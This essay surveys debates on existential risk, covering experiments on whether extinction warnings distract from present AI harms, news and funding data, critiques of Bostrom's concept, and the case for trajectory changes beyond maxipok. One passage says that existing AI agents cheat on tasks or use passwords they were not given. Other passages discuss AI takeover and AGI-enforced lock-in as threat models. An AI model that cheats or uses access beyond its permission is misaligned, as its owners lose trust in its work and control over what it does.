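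The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The *P*-value in brackets is roughly how often chance alone would produce a result at least as large, after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction three or four would be expected to look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

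| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

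The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. In every group in the June study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

One result does fit the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention from present harms. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result just missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in June. June was the better test because it had more participants and each rated every kind of outcome, whereas each person in May rated only one.

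These experiments can't settle how people respond to years of coverage, since participants read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away. Respondents can also give high ratings to both extinction and biased software, but a legislature that spends time on one has less for the other. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the others shows the effect of adding stories about extinction, whereas a newspaper with limited space may print such a story in place of one about biased software. Hoes was careful about this in a University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present ones.

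### Does doom make people give up?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a different complaint, which would matter even if nobody were distracted from present harms. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that a constant "drumbeat of doom" makes people fatalistic. People who think humanity is finished anyway, he suggests, have little reason to give up the convenience of fossil fuels or press governments to rethink their nuclear weapons. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that, with such a grim future ahead, people should focus on themselves and their loved ones.

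The survey only weakly supports his claim. It does not show that warnings caused the gloom, or that the gloom caused people to turn inward. People who already distrust the wider world may be more ready to believe that it is ending. The majority among pessimists is also weak evidence unless a smaller share of optimists agreed, and people who look after their family first may still vote for arms control. Defenders of research on existential risk reply that fear can also motivate people, and that some of them took up the work because of it. They also do not usually tell people that humanity is doomed. Bostrom counted future lives to show how much there is to save.

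Pinker's own example of a false alarm is also evidence against the idea that warnings make people fatalistic. In the 1990s, programmers warned that older software would fail in 2000 because it stored only the last two digits of the year. Governments and companies spent an estimated $100 billion on repairs. Pinker thinks the threat turned out to be trivial, although others say some of the repairs had real benefits. If he is right, people overreacted to the warning rather than giving up, perhaps because programmers knew what to fix.

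A later study suggests that warnings of extinction fail to move most people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The research team includes professional campaigners, and failing to rouse people is different from making them despair. But if the finding is right, someone who wants the public to care about extinction has a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

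### What the newspapers print

Existential risk does not seem to have dominated news coverage of AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles about the negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6 percent) mentioned societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9 percent mentioned risks to legal rights, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Only 7.2 percent mentioned existential risks.

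The researchers used a language model to sort the articles, and it put about 15 percent of 1,060 hand-labeled examples in a plainly wrong category. Errors of that size could shift the figures by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of seven to one. Many articles behind paywalls are also missing. The pattern also fits *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), which found that three leading American dailies emphasize everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculation about the future.

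Environmental damage got the least coverage of the six categories, at 1.9 percent, so campaigners against AI's water and power use can fairly complain that extinction gets almost four times as much. These figures don't show that coverage of extinction reduced coverage of environmental damage. Showing that would require tracking coverage of present harms through the spring of 2023, when the extinction warnings became prominent, and separating the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which had made every kind of AI story more common.

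The total amount of AI risk coverage is not fixed either. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles related to AI risks of any kind rises from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025. This roughly 25-fold increase left room for more stories about both extinction and bias. The extra articles must have taken space from other subjects, though, and Richards and colleagues also worry about distraction from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The studies of AI coverage can't test that because they leave out articles on other subjects.

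One piece of evidence, however, suggests that talk of existential risk may draw attention from present harms. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, monitors news reports about AI incidents and hazards, and notes that these get more media attention than before but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Talk of extinction could explain that fall, but an increase in stories about new products and share prices seems at least as likely an explanation. Present harms also compete with one another for coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and shows that some themes' share of coverage grows over time while others' shrinks.

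### Who gets the money?

Work on present harms still receives funding. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation and nine other American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program to support work on AI in areas such as labor, education, democracy and the arts. The first grants, listed in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, include $500,000 to help journalists report on AI and the same amount to a group that wants to hold technology companies accountable for their effects on the economy.

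Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks, allocated about $34 million in 2025, including about $29 million for AI. These figures do not show which side has more money, because the fund is only one donor. The largest funder of AI safety, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, listed 184 AI grants in 2025.

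Even complete funding totals would not show whether one cause took money from the other. A donor who cares only about human survival would probably not have paid for a study of biased hiring software, so that donor's gift takes nothing away from the study. One subject does lose out to the other when a single budget has to cover both, as at a national research council or a university department with one post to fill. The claim about research money remains untested until someone checks whether such funders moved grants from one subject to the other after 2023. The researchers themselves seem not to have been captivated by existential risk, since very few of those in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named it as their main worry.

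### Lawmakers' time

Limited attention should matter most in a legislature, where a bill that misses its slot may wait a year. Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs of distraction from present harms and found little. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. The British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023 emphasized existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues regard that as normal for an international meeting, much as a climate summit concentrates on warming and leaves air pollution to others.

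Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and a few well-known cases can't establish how lawmakers spend their time. The California example can also support the critics, because legislators worked on the catastrophic-risk bill and it didn't become law. A list of the bills Newsom signed doesn't show what else they might have done with that time. A proper test would count bills, hearings and staff by type of risk, before and after 2023, and compare legislatures where the warnings were prominent with those where they weren't. Nobody seems to have published such a test, including for 2025 and 2026, when governments had much more AI policy to make.

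Sometimes the two concerns conflict directly, and more time would not help. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on the open release of AI models. Such limits might keep dangerous systems from spreading but would also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and for small companies to compete with large ones. Swoboda and colleagues concede a milder case, in which a regulator worried about bias requires companies to clean their training data, which may do nothing against an existential threat.

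In other cases, one measure addresses both present harms and existential risk. An AI agent that cheats on its task or uses passwords it was not given is a problem for its owner today, and Christiano's fear of a takeover starts from the same behavior. A rule requiring companies to test for such behavior and report it would be useful for both concerns. In 2023 Richards and colleagues could describe existential risk as a matter of hypothetical future systems, but that is harder to do now that existing agents behave this way.

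The evidence therefore suggests that warnings of extinction do not make the public care less about present harms, at least in the short run, and that they do not dominate the news. It is still unknown whether they have diverted money or legislative time from other work. The critics' case is best supported where they can name a particular measure, such as a limit on open models, and show who would be worse off under it.

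## Is existential risk a sound category for research?

Critics who think existential risk gets too much attention don't usually dispute the concept itself. Some of the sharpest criticism of the concept has come from researchers who study such catastrophes. When Cremer and Kemp released *Democratising Risk* in 2021, Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They want research on human extinction to continue, but they think the field defines existential risk using one unusual set of values and gives advice that could do serious harm.

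### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines strong longtermism with transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanists hope that people will use technology to become more than human, with longer lives and more powerful minds. Total utilitarians think the best world is the one with the most well-being, so adding happy people makes a world better. Anyone who holds all three views will see enormous value in a future where technology has developed as far as it can, and will count anything that prevents such a future as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp admit that few authors accept every part of the approach, but they find much of it in most of the field's best-known books.

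On Bostrom's definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would group these together. They go a little too far in saying that the definition makes the two outcomes morally equivalent, since things in one category can differ in badness, but maxipok does treat them alike. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that such figures can't show that the approach is wrong, but the figures are a reason not to let it define a subject that concerns everybody.

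Ord tried to avoid the problem by leaving humanity's "potential" open. He proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a discussion of what it wants to become. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity is safe without knowing what it is trying to protect. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares more about freedom or equality than about industry might not. He has therefore already made one of the judgments he meant to leave to the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp give Bostrom some credit for stating his values openly, which lets readers reject them.

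### Separating extinction from its ethics

Their solution is to divide the subject between philosophers and scientists. Philosophers would study whether and why extinction is bad, and which kinds of society are worth having. Scientists would study what could cause a global catastrophe or kill everyone, without waiting for the philosophers to agree. An epidemiologist can estimate the chance that a virus leaves no survivors without deciding how much 10¹⁶ unborn people matter. The division might also keep people from confusing extinction with existential catastrophe in general. Journalists often report Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe of any kind as the chance of extinction.

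This works well for extinction, which is easy to define, but less well for disasters that people survive. One of Cremer and Kemp's greatest fears is a government that uses the threat of extinction to entrench its power. Humanity would survive that, so a science of extinction would not cover it, and a count of deaths might not either. To explain why a permanent tyranny belongs on the same list as a plague, we need some idea of a future that people have lost. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most ethical views would reject, which should be easier than agreeing on the best future. That seems right, but it keeps more of Bostrom's concept than the rest of their paper suggests.

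Cremer and Kemp also object to using expected value. For an unprecedented danger, the probability is largely a guess and the value is a moral opinion, yet their product looks like a measurement. *Democratising Risk* itself shows how easily such numbers go unchecked. It repeats Bostrom's mistaken result about a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point and misreports his 10⁵⁴ years of life as 10⁵⁴ people. Cremer and Kemp would use a plausibility threshold to keep the most speculative dangers from absorbing the field's money. Any cut-off has the faults that Kosonen and others found in ignoring small probabilities, but these matter less to a research funder, who has to turn down many proposals anyway.

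### When the remedy does harm

Response risk is the danger that a measure against one harm will cause another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change includes it in its assessments, and Cremer and Kemp think researchers who study extinction should too. They worry most about emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Fear of a sudden nuclear war had earlier led the country to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear strike. One study of natural disasters found more deaths where governments had used more emergency provisions, after accounting for the severity of the disaster. The reason may only be that badly run governments both seize powers and handle disasters poorly.

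Bostrom's definition has the advantage here of letting us weigh the remedy against the danger. Suppose a surveillance system would lower the chance of extinction from an engineered plague by half a percentage point, but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one point. If the dictatorship would destroy most of humanity's potential, both outcomes are existential catastrophes. The system then increases the total risk by about half a point, so under maxipok we should reject it, whereas someone who counted only extinctions would approve it.

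The surveillance example comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, some capability will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless states become much better at stopping dangerous individuals, cooperating with one another, or both.

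Bostrom then describes a possible form of such policing, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can send the police or a drone. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, which is at least 8,000 people today. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean at least 800,000 innocent prisoners.

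*Democratising Risk* is unfair to Bostrom when it calls surveillance and preventive policing his "preferred solution". He treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that surveillance could protect despots and that a world government might fall into the wrong hands, and he says his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He argues that a society that wanted a general defense against easy mass destruction would need surveillance, perhaps before anyone invented the technology. He more directly supports narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He also advises against work on an easier way to enrich uranium, so he does not think that every technology must go ahead.

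Still, Bostrom says his hypothesis gives the world another reason to develop these powers, and he considers building the system in advance and leaving it on standby. The paper opens with a list of policy implications that mentions worldwide surveillance but not the danger of despots. A minister who read only that list would get the recommendation without the warning, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp fear.

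In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data supporting the common claim that small groups can do more and more damage with germs, bombs or computers. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law".

Dropping the concept of existential risk would not remove this danger. Bostrom's argument applies even to a disaster that kills 15 percent of humanity, or one that more than halves the world's output for over a decade, and people could recover from either. The Patriot Act followed attacks that killed about 3,000 people. Cremer and Kemp propose that assemblies of ordinary citizens debate any remedy, since those citizens will bear its risks. This could stop a small group of experts from imposing extreme measures in quiet times, but it might do less after an attack, when, as Bostrom predicts, the public may demand them.

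### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Another complaint in *Democratising Risk* is that the field studies threats one at a time and asks whether each could kill everyone. Researchers on natural disasters work differently. An earthquake in an empty desert harms nobody, while the same earthquake under a badly built city may kill thousands. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first published in 2018, apply this idea to the end of the world:

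existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is the weakness that makes people succumb to it, such as poorly constructed buildings. Exposure is whatever brings the two together, such as a city's location on a fault.

An analyst who looks only at the hazard of an enormous volcanic eruption will ask how often such eruptions happen and whether anyone could prevent one, and may conclude that little can be done. An analyst who uses all three terms will also ask how the eruption would kill people. Most of the deaths would come from hunger, because particles in the upper atmosphere would block sunlight and crops would fail. Soot from burning cities after a nuclear war could do the same. Liu and colleagues put no numbers into their formula, so the table uses illustrative ones to show why it matters how a catastrophe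 kills. The 5 percent chance of nuclear war and the 0.1 percent existential risk from it are Ord's estimates, and the other inputs are invented. The last column assumes that emergency food supplies would halve the chance that famine leads to a collapse without recovery.

| Hazard | Chance this century | Chance that it darkens farmland worldwide | Chance that famine then ends in permanent collapse | Existential risk | Risk with emergency food |
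|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enormous eruption | 0.1% | 50% | 4% | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | 50% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The food program removes fifty times as much risk from nuclear war as from volcanoes, so someone who studied only volcanoes would miss nearly all of its value.

The older method is still the right one for some dangers. If a collider turned the Earth into strange matter, everyone would be exposed and no amount of stored food would help, so only the hazard matters. Liu and colleagues accept this for the most extreme physical disasters. Intelligent adversaries raise another difficulty because, unlike volcanoes, they can adapt to people's defenses. A terrorist who learns that a city has protected its water may attack its power supply instead. Halving one weakness would then lower the risk by less than half.

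The broader approach can also take in too much. The vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues list include flaws in computer chips, distrust of governments, dependence on a few staple crops, and greetings that spread disease. All of these could contribute to a catastrophe, but a government can't give priority to everything that might. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the added complexity makes it harder to frame a response. The list is most useful where it includes weaknesses that people maintain on purpose. The United States, for example, keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, though the warning may be false. This strengthens deterrence but raises the chance of accidental war, and a treaty or new orders could change this policy.

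### Catastrophe by accumulation

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could also destroy humanity's prospects gradually. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt disaster, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes irreversible collapse.

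Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Propaganda tailored to each person has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and constant surveillance has eroded trust in government. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these problems alone, but each makes the others harder to solve.

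Kasirzadeh's account of how AI could cause a global catastrophe is plausible. The step from there to an existential catastrophe is weaker, because a society can lose trust and jobs, and even collapse, and later recover. Kasirzadeh compares the process to the buildup of greenhouse gases, but doesn't estimate its probability or settle how anyone would recognize the critical threshold. Bostrom's definition of existential risk does include gradual processes. His 2002 paper had a class of "whimpers", in which civilization gradually and irrevocably loses what people value.

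If Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right, it changes the argument about distraction, because some work on present harms, such as protecting power grids from attack, also reduces existential risk. By contrast, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of biased AI, were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

### Three waves

The field had begun to change before Cremer and Kemp wrote. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) divide its history up to 2020 into three waves. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and was strongly transhumanist. Its researchers usually studied one cause at a time, such as an asteroid or a virus, traced the steps by which it could lead to disaster, and looked for a way to interrupt them.

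The second wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good. Its members brought expected-value reasoning, surveys of experts and a lot of money, and they ranked problems by how important, neglected and tractable they were. The third wave drew in people from ecology, disaster studies and public policy, who tend to study how whole systems fail and who don't share one ethical theory. One of them, the lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, complains that the field prefers "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological and fit neatly into one discipline, to "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and overfishing.

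The waves overlap. Beard and Torres thought that a large portion of the field's scholars, perhaps a significant majority, were still effective altruists with longtermist convictions. They discuss *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* with the third wave, although its author began the first. Beard and Torres both work in the field, and Torres coined some of the third wave's vocabulary, so it is not surprising that their history presents the third wave rather favorably. Later work on AI mixes the approaches. Kasirzadeh, for example, studies whole systems but keeps Ord's definition.

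### What the shared category is good for

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, introduce a collection that includes Liu and colleagues' paper. They welcome that paper's criticism of the narrow focus on "knock out" events but still think researchers should study catastrophic and existential risks as a class. Like Bostrom, they distinguish the two kinds of risk by whether humanity could recover.

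That difference matters even to someone who gives no weight to unborn generations. Airlines became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and changed the rules. Nobody can do this after an unrecoverable catastrophe, so the precautions have to work the first time, and researchers have few past cases to learn from. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody knows enough about societies to say in advance which disasters would be permanent. They are right that the boundary is unclear, but the chance of recovery can still be higher in one case than in another, and researchers can study what would raise it. Instead of asking whether an event is an existential risk, Cremer and Kemp would ask how much it adds to the overall chance of extinction. Researchers can ask the same about permanent collapse.

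The shared category may also reveal common causes and remedies, as with the emergency food. According to Beard and Torres, research on nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war, drew partly on a 1980 study which proposed that dust from an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. The connection was real, but scientists found it without the category, two decades before Bostrom defined existential risk.

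There is a stronger case that the category draws attention to neglected dangers. Bostrom observed that scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh list seven research groups founded between 2003 and 2016 to study such risks, a chapter on existential risk in a 2014 report by Britain's chief scientific adviser, and a later report sponsored by the Finnish government. Separate specialists in asteroids and viruses seem unlikely to have produced these groups and reports, though none of this proves that anyone is safer.

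Defenders can accept that the category depends partly on values, as Bostrom does for some of his four classes. "Disease" and "pollution" are also partly evaluative terms, and scientists use both without trouble because people mostly agree about which cases count. People would probably agree about extinction and lasting tyranny too, but not about a comfortable world that stops inventing things. A research program that wants public support would therefore do better to leave that last case out.

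Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh also suggest using existential risk as a framework for assessing new technologies. One of their contributors, John Halstead, examined whether research on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere would raise or lower existential risk, and Cremer and Kemp discuss the same technology. The spraying seems unlikely to cause a global catastrophe directly, and it might prevent dangerous warming. But if a war or a pandemic stopped it for long, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly, when people were least able to cope. A climate scientist, a virologist and an expert on nuclear war could each miss that danger by keeping to their own subject.

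## Should avoiding existential catastrophe be the only long-term aim?

Some longtermists accept existential risk as a sound concept but think it leaves out much of what people could do for the distant future. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. If the founders of a world government wrote a mediocre constitution that nobody could ever amend, humanity would survive and keep most of its potential, but everyone born afterward would live with the faults. Under Maxipok, the only aim is to make an outcome without existential catastrophe as likely as possible, so writing a better constitution would not count as an improvement.

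### Bostrom's condition

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agreed with Bostrom that humanity's long-term potential matters most, but doubted that preventing catastrophes was always the best way to serve it. Other events can also have lasting effects. A different group of men would have written a different US Constitution, and it is hard to change once written. The invention of the light bulb mattered less in this way, because somebody else would soon have invented it if Thomas Edison had not. Beckstead used "trajectory change" broadly enough to include existential catastrophes as the extreme case, and he thought longtermists should consider the whole range of such changes.

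He sent the post to Bostrom, whose e-mailed reply appears at the end. Bostrom pointed out that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be correct, but that a principle weakened to "do what is best" helps nobody. He said his own concept is more useful to the extent that likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If many equally plausible futures vary by degrees, the concept is less useful and we need a more complicated calculation.

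Bostrom gave two reasons to think that the condition roughly holds. Extinction is close to all or nothing, and many good-enough civilizations might approach the best possible course over time. But he granted that global values and cooperation may vary by degrees, and that the long-term outcome may vary with them. He made this large qualification in a comment on someone else's post, eleven years after he first proposed maxipok.

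### Two ways to improve the future

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, set out to test whether the condition holds. They begin by dividing an action's impact into two parts, using four quantities:

- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take action x.
- Pb is the same probability if we take the baseline action b, which means wasting the time or money we control.
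- Kx is the expected value of the future if we take action x and no existential catastrophe occurs.
- Kb is the same expected value under the baseline action.

If a future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, the gain from action x is:

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term, which they call existential impact, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. Maxipok includes only existential impact.

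In the main example, new biological weapons will soon allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone. There is a 1 percent risk that such an attack will cause extinction this century, and a strong world government would eliminate that risk. It would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. The table ignores all other risks and sets the value of a future without the world government at 1.

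| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The government's existential impact is 0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, so it makes the future worse by 0.04. Following maxipok would still mean supporting it, because its existential impact is positive. A permanent dictatorship might count as an existential catastrophe, but a loss of 5 percent is too small to count as one.

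The verdict depends on the danger passing within a century. If terrorists posed the same 1 percent risk in each of the next six centuries, humanity would have only a 94 percent chance of surviving them without the government. Because nearly all of the future's value would come after those six centuries, the government would then be slightly better. This doesn't vindicate maxipok, which would still ignore the 5 percent. But anyone who includes trajectory changes in the calculation also has to include later risks, which are no easier to estimate.

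### Do futures come in two kinds?

Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly every likely future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and if we could not bring about anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it is true, and futures within each group differ little in value, then any trajectory impact must be small. They consider three ways to defend the assumption.

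One possibility is that good societies converge, so that any civilization good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value will eventually achieve 90 percent. Wealth might help, because once people have everything they want for themselves, even a weak desire to do good could determine how they spend the rest.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no natural limit. A person might want to collect as many star systems as possible, and if many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Generous people may also be wrong about what is good and build endless temples to their god. An immortal dictator might learn what morality requires and ignore it, or deliberately avoid learning it. The dictator example is a good answer to anyone who thinks convergence is inevitable, but Bostrom had claimed only that "many" good civilizations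 would converge, and a world under a sufficiently bad dictator would already count as a catastrophe by his definition.

Another defense is that value has a ceiling. This idea also offers some protection against Pascal's mugger. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free and peaceful lives on a restored Earth. Few of us would trade this future for a gamble with a 99.9 percent risk of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something even better. If such a world is near the ceiling, many futures may be about as good as the best.

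The ceiling on value has to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to reach, yet high enough that we are not near it today. Bad futures pose another problem. Making a wonderful world ten times larger may not make it ten times better, but making a world of torment ten times larger does seem to make it about ten times worse. People might eventually reach 10²² star systems, so the worst possible future could be more than 10²² times as bad as a wonderful one is good. Anyone who gives that worst future a probability above 1 in 10²² would then have to conclude, contrary to maxipok, that humanity's survival is bad in expectation.

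This objection has the same structure as the mugging, with a threat instead of a promise, so someone who discounts tiny probabilities can resist it. MacAskill himself is drawn to a ceiling on value. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, he considered trading a good future confined to the solar system for a 10 percent chance of one twenty times the size and a 90 percent chance of extinction. The gamble has twice the expected value if value grows in proportion to size, but he found it hard to accept. He thought the alternatives also had serious problems and called the whole subject "a mess".

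The remaining defense is that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all the others. If some arrangement of matter produces a thousand times as much value per unit of energy as almost anything else people are likely to build, a civilization that doesn't build it achieves almost nothing by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, which suggests that some experiences are vastly better than others. But the senses tend to respond less to each further increase in a stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

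MacAskill and Assadi also ask us to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of our lives and three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by almost ten years that feel neither good nor bad. The ten good years seem at least as attractive to most of us, though the three days would contain more total value if each day were more than about 1,200 times better. We may just be bad at imagining the three days. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided on this defense, which seems right, since nobody has experienced what the best minds could feel.

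### Shared resources, doubt and lock-in

Different groups may control different parts of space, so the future could be partly good even if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest. If people who want the best uses control 30 percent of the resources, the future will be worth about 30 percent of what it could be. If they control 60 percent, it will be worth twice as much. Slightly increasing their share is then a trajectory change that matters a great deal. This is MacAskill and Assadi's most persuasive argument against Dichotomy, because it doesn't require them to settle what is valuable. It works best if there are a few large groups. With millions of small ones, the average might be about the same whatever we did, and survival would again be the main thing to influence.

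MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Someone who gives Dichotomy a 50 percent chance, and otherwise expects futures of every quality, should still expect a good chance of something in between. A defender of Dichotomy can answer that the stakes are higher if it is true, so we should act as if it were. They reply that this reasoning has no stopping point. If a view on which the best uses are a thousand times better outweighs one on which they are ten times better, then a view on which they are a hundred thousand times better outweighs both, unless we are at least a hundred times less confident in it. We would end up following whichever view has the most extreme stakes, which is fanaticism about moral theories.

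All of this matters only if trajectory changes last, and empires and religions have come and gone, while extinction is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in, a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is reasonably likely this century and at least as likely as extinction. They describe two ways it could happen. First, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level abilities in all areas, could enforce a constitution forever, because software can copy itself, keep backups and check its goals against the original. Second, the first division of space might last if a group that holds a star system can defend it against much stronger attackers. Temporary power could also lead to lock-in, because a dictator who held power for only ten years could use them to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive in that time.

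The philosopher Andreas Mogensen questioned this in the symposium. He thought the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions were much more likely to fade over time than the effects of extinction, unless something locked them in. His gut reaction was that extinction this century was at least as likely as lock-in, though he hadn't thought about it much. Neither philosopher had much evidence. A machine that could preserve its goals for a thousand years may be possible, but nobody has built one or tested whether it could be overthrown.

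The argument works only if lock-in is very nearly permanent. Suppose the world government has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in each century, so that it lasts 100 centuries on average, and civilization recovers completely afterward. If humanity would otherwise flourish for a billion years, a 5 percent loss over 100 centuries is only about one two-millionth of the total, while removing the 1 percent risk of extinction saves a hundredth of it. The government that looked like a mistake would then be well worth accepting. Later catastrophes may also cut short the benefits of trajectory changes, which is the difficulty Thorstad raised for Bostrom, and someone may reverse the changes themselves.

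Doubt about lasting effects would not restore the case for maxipok either. If only extinction has lasting effects, the sensible aim is the survival of some civilization from Earth, even one run by machines. An AI takeover would leave such a civilization in place, so preventing a takeover would lose the high priority that Ord gives it.

### How far short might the future fall?

MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) compares the size of the two problems. The *Supplement* (2025), from Forethought, the research group that published the essays, sets out the model behind them. In this model, the expected value of the future is roughly the product of Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. MacAskill measures Flourishing as a share of the value of the best feasible future, which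 he defines as one where things go exceptionally well.

MacAskill thinks our chance of surviving the century is above 80 percent, but that a surviving civilization will probably achieve less than 10 percent of the best feasible value. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 percent, removing all the risk would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best feasible would add as much as removing all the risk. MacAskill adds that a world that only just escapes catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, so the futures we save may be worse than average.

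This result depends mostly on the 10 percent figure. Someone who thinks the happy world of a hundred billion people is nearly as good as any future could be might put Flourishing at 90 percent. Removing the risk would then add 18 percent, and perfecting the future would add only 8.

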